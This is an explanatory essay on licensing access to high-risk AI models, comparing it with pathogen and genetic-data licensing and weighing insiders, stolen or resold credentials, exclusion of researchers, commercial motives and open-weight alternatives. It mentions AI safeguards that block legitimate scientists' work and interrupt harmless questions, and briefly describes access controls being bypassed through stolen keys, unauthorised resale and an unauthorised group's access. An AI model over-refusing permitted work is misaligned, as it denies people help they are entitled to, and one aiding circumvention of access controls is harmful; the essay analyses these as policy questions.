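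Since January 2023, China's rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, images and sound, have required providers to confirm users' real identities, for example through a phone number or identity card. A phone number helps the police find a user but doesn't show whether that user is a virologist. The check also doesn't cover anyone abroad who downloads a Chinese open-weight model.

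As of December 2026, whether the law requires verification depends on the country and on what counts as verification. China's rules require a user's name, but none of the laws mentioned here requires a provider to check a user's profession or purpose before answering a dangerous question.

A government order can make it necessary to verify customers' nationality without mentioning verification. The American order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban included the company's foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. If it had already known every customer's nationality, it might have been able to keep serving the Americans.

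### Licences for pathogens and for genetic data

The United States has licensed access to one kind of material, dangerous pathogens, since the 1990s and to one kind of information, large collections of human genetic data, since the 2000s.

| | Select agent programme | Controlled genetic data |
|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | Possessing, using or transferring listed pathogens and toxins | Obtaining data on people's genes and health |
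| Who decides | The CDC or the agriculture department, after an FBI check | A committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) |
| Main checks | The laboratory's security, and each person's criminal record and other legal bars | The scientist's post, the institution's signature and whether the project fits what participants agreed to |
| Renewal | At least every three years | Every year |

The select agent programme does not restrict reading. A scientist who fails the FBI check can still study every published paper on anthrax but may not keep the bacteria. Regulators can count laboratories, lock freezers and inspect inventories, but they have no equivalent controls over ideas.

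Failures of licensed access have often involved mistakes by approved people. Between 2004 and 2015, an Army laboratory in Utah sent anthrax samples to almost 200 other laboratories, believing it had killed the spores, but some were still alive. Background checks couldn't have prevented that, because nobody meant any harm. Inventories also miss samples that nobody knows exist, such as the smallpox vials from the 1950s that workers found in a storage room on the NIH campus in 2014.

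The controls also held back a lot of research. Dias and colleagues estimated in 2010 that after the rules tightened in 2002, work on these pathogens produced between a fifth and half as many papers per dollar as before. Some of that money may have bought safer laboratories, which a count of papers doesn't measure.

Genetic data is closer to AI answers, because an approved user can copy it. In 2022 Cleveland State University dismissed a tenured professor after the NIH found that he had broken the conditions attached to its restricted genetic data. He had used the data in research on ancestry and intelligence. His university post meant that a check of credentials alone would have passed him. The NIH could suspend his access but couldn't undo what he had already done with the data.

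Officials can also misjudge what is safe to publish. In 2008 researchers showed that someone who had a person's DNA profile could tell from a study's summary statistics whether that person had taken part. The NIH had put such statistics on public web pages because they seemed to reveal nothing about individuals. It quickly moved them behind its access controls, but anyone who had already downloaded them kept their copies.

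An AI tier licenses information, so it has the same problem with copies. But while the NIH traditionally handed over a whole dataset and relied on yearly reports to learn how scientists used it, the provider of a hosted model gives one answer at a time and can see each question. If a scientist approved to study vaccines starts asking about something else, the provider has a chance to notice before answering.

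### The approved insider

People who argue against trusting credentials usually cite the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory. He died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the spores came from, so some doubt remains.

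If the FBI correctly identified the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, almost any licensing scheme would have approved him. He had the training, a government employer and a good reason to handle the bacteria. The FBI began checking individual scientists after the attacks, and he kept working with anthrax for several years under those checks. In 2011 a panel led by a psychiatrist reported that his medical records contained enough warning signs to disqualify him. The select agent programme has since added continuing assessments of people who work with the most dangerous pathogens.

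Ivins was already an expert and had the bacteria, so a model's advice might have helped him little. A model could help other insiders more, such as a vaccine researcher who knows one family of viruses and wants to work on another. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that insiders can get around verification, authorisation and monitoring.

One defence is to keep the tier small. If r is the chance that any one approved user intends harm and N is the number of users, the chance of admitting at least one such person is:

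P = 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

Suppose one approved user in 10,000 intends harm, a number invented for illustration. A group of 75, the limit for Anthropic's Red Team tier, would have about a 0.75% chance of including such a person, and a group of 10,000 would have about a 63% chance. A company that wants to sell its licensed tier widely therefore can't rely on vetting alone, even if the vetting is very good.

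Both companies leave much of the work of spotting dangerous insiders to the customer. OpenAI asks customers to name someone to watch for them, and Anthropic asks organisations applying for its higher tiers to attest that they do background checks. Anthropic is also developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which automated monitoring runs on data held in the customer's own storage. Anthropic says the customer does any human review by default. This protects trade secrets, but a laboratory that has failed to notice a dangerous colleague in person may also miss the signs in a log. For the most dangerous subjects, it would be safer to have someone outside the customer's organisation review the alerts too.

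### Borrowed and stolen credentials

A provider may approve a qualified person and then give access to someone else. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory technician with links to white supremacist groups, ordered plague bacteria from a Maryland supplier using the letterhead of a laboratory that didn't exist. The supplier sent the bacteria. The case helped persuade Congress to regulate transfers of dangerous pathogens in 1996.

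Modern identity checks are harder to fool than checks that rely on a letterhead. Anthropic may ask an individual for a physical identity document and a live selfie, and it prefers evidence it can confirm in a public registry. But criminals don't need to forge an identity if they can take over the account of someone who has already passed. According to a headline on the technology site VKTR, an unauthorised group reportedly got access to Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" days after launch.

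An API key is a kind of password that lets a program use the model, and a thief who copies one can use it from anywhere. Anthropic's rules sensibly limit how long a stolen key works. The Defense tier requires organisations to replace keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it stops accepting long-lived keys. A key stolen at a random moment in a seven-day life works for another three and a half days on average, compared with about six months for a key that lasts a year.

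Someone can still ask many questions in three and a half days, so short-lived keys work best alongside monitoring for unusual use. They also don't stop a scientist from lending a laptop to a friend or pasting answers into an email.

Resale is a larger version of the same problem. Anthropic found an unauthorised platform serving dozens of life scientists, which shows that there is demand for resold access. Anthropic requires approved security firms to apply separately before they use the programme for clients, and it doesn't yet permit products that let those clients prompt the model themselves. It can withdraw access from anyone who breaks these rules, but only after it discovers the breach.

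### Who gets shut out

Independent researchers have few ways to get licensed access. OpenAI's biology programmes accept organisations. Anthropic lets individuals on a paid plan apply for only the lowest of its three cybersecurity tiers. An amateur who tests software can get some help through that tier, but would need an employer or their own company to reach the Red Team tier.

Access can also depend on country. GPT-Rosalind was available only in the United States for its first five months, and Mythos 5.1 went first to American organisations. The NIH similarly barred institutions in six countries, including China, Russia and Iran, from its controlled data collections in April 2025. Such rules are easy to enforce, but they treat a cancer researcher in Shanghai the same as a weapons scientist.

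A programme open to applicants worldwide can still be harder for some organisations to enter than for others. The higher cybersecurity tiers require background checks, company email accounts and devices that the organisation controls. If a biology programme had the same rules, a large drug company would meet them easily, but a small hospital laboratory whose staff use their own laptops would find it difficult.

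Discounted access to AI models doesn't by itself lift the restrictions on their use. When Anthropic announced its support for scientists, it offered 10,000 free or discounted places to researchers around the world if the head of an academic or non-profit laboratory verified their position. Biologists and chemists who passed that check still had to use Opus models for their professional work, because the more capable Fable models would block it.

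Defenders of licensing can reply that people outside the tier lose less than they used to. Anthropic reports that its latest biology safeguards interrupt harmless medical and elementary biology questions 85% less often than the ones it launched with Fable 5. That helps a student or a worried parent, but not a researcher in a poor country who needs an advanced answer and who, with few colleagues to ask, might gain the most from a good AI model.

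Sponsorship is a partial answer. OpenAI has extended GPT-Rosalind to CEPI, an international coalition that develops vaccines against epidemics, including the Ebola outbreak then under way. A university or health ministry could also vouch for nearby scientists who can't meet the requirements alone. In both arrangements, scientists still depend on someone else's approval, and those without a sponsor could lose time looking for one during an emergency.

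### A rule that suits the seller

Licensing also suits the companies that grant the licences. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's first programme for restricted models, began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, including large technology, cloud, security and financial firms, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It launched Mythos 5 in June and offered it first through the same project.

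Security is a decent reason to start with large firms. A flaw in a widely used operating system can affect millions of people, so its maker should probably be among the first to look for one. But large firms also compete with smaller ones that had to wait. Approval also has some value as advertising. Cyberhaven (2026), a security company, announced that Anthropic had selected it for the Cyber Verification Program.

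The higher tiers also bring in business, since organisations need an Enterprise plan or a paid developer account to apply. The models' prices give less support to the objection that safety is an excuse for selling a luxury product. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East lists the same price for Mythos 5 as for Fable 5, so Anthropic wasn't charging approved users extra per word, which would have been an obvious step if that had been its aim.

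Caution may please investors as well. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after it announced the November delays (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The reason is unclear because rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated over the same weekend. Amodei says he hopes careful companies will gain staff and customers, because competitors will then copy them. He also argues that Anthropic has given up revenue to act responsibly.

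A safety rule can be genuine even if it benefits the company commercially. Pharmacies profit from prescription laws, and the laws still prevent some poisonings. But suspicion is reasonable when the seller writes the rule, judges the applicants and publishes no figures. Each company could address much of that suspicion by reporting how many applicants it accepts by country, size and type of organisation, and by letting an outsider check a sample of the rejections.

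### When a free model gives the same help

A licence loses most of its value if someone can get equally good help without one. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, answered nearly all of SecureBio's restricted questions, though its answers were not necessarily correct.

Specialised biology software is often open as well. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. The survey found no correlation between how useful a tool was for misuse and how hard it was to obtain, which suggests developers weren't restricting the riskiest tools any more than the others.

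The availability of open models is the most serious objection, because better vetting can't answer it. Even a perfect check on GPT-Rosalind's customers wouldn't stop someone who uses an open model instead of applying. The reply is that open models still trail the best hosted ones by some months, so licensed access lets vaccine developers and security teams use a new ability before people who intend harm can get it.

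That reply supports a temporary licence. Companies have reasons to keep a licensed tier running after it stops protecting anyone, since it attracts business customers and makes them look responsible. A better rule would be to test the leading open-weight models on each restricted category every few months. Once one of them gives equally reliable help, the provider should usually stop asking for credentials in that category. By then the check would mostly delay honest users, and the provider could still watch for people who reveal a plan to hurt someone.
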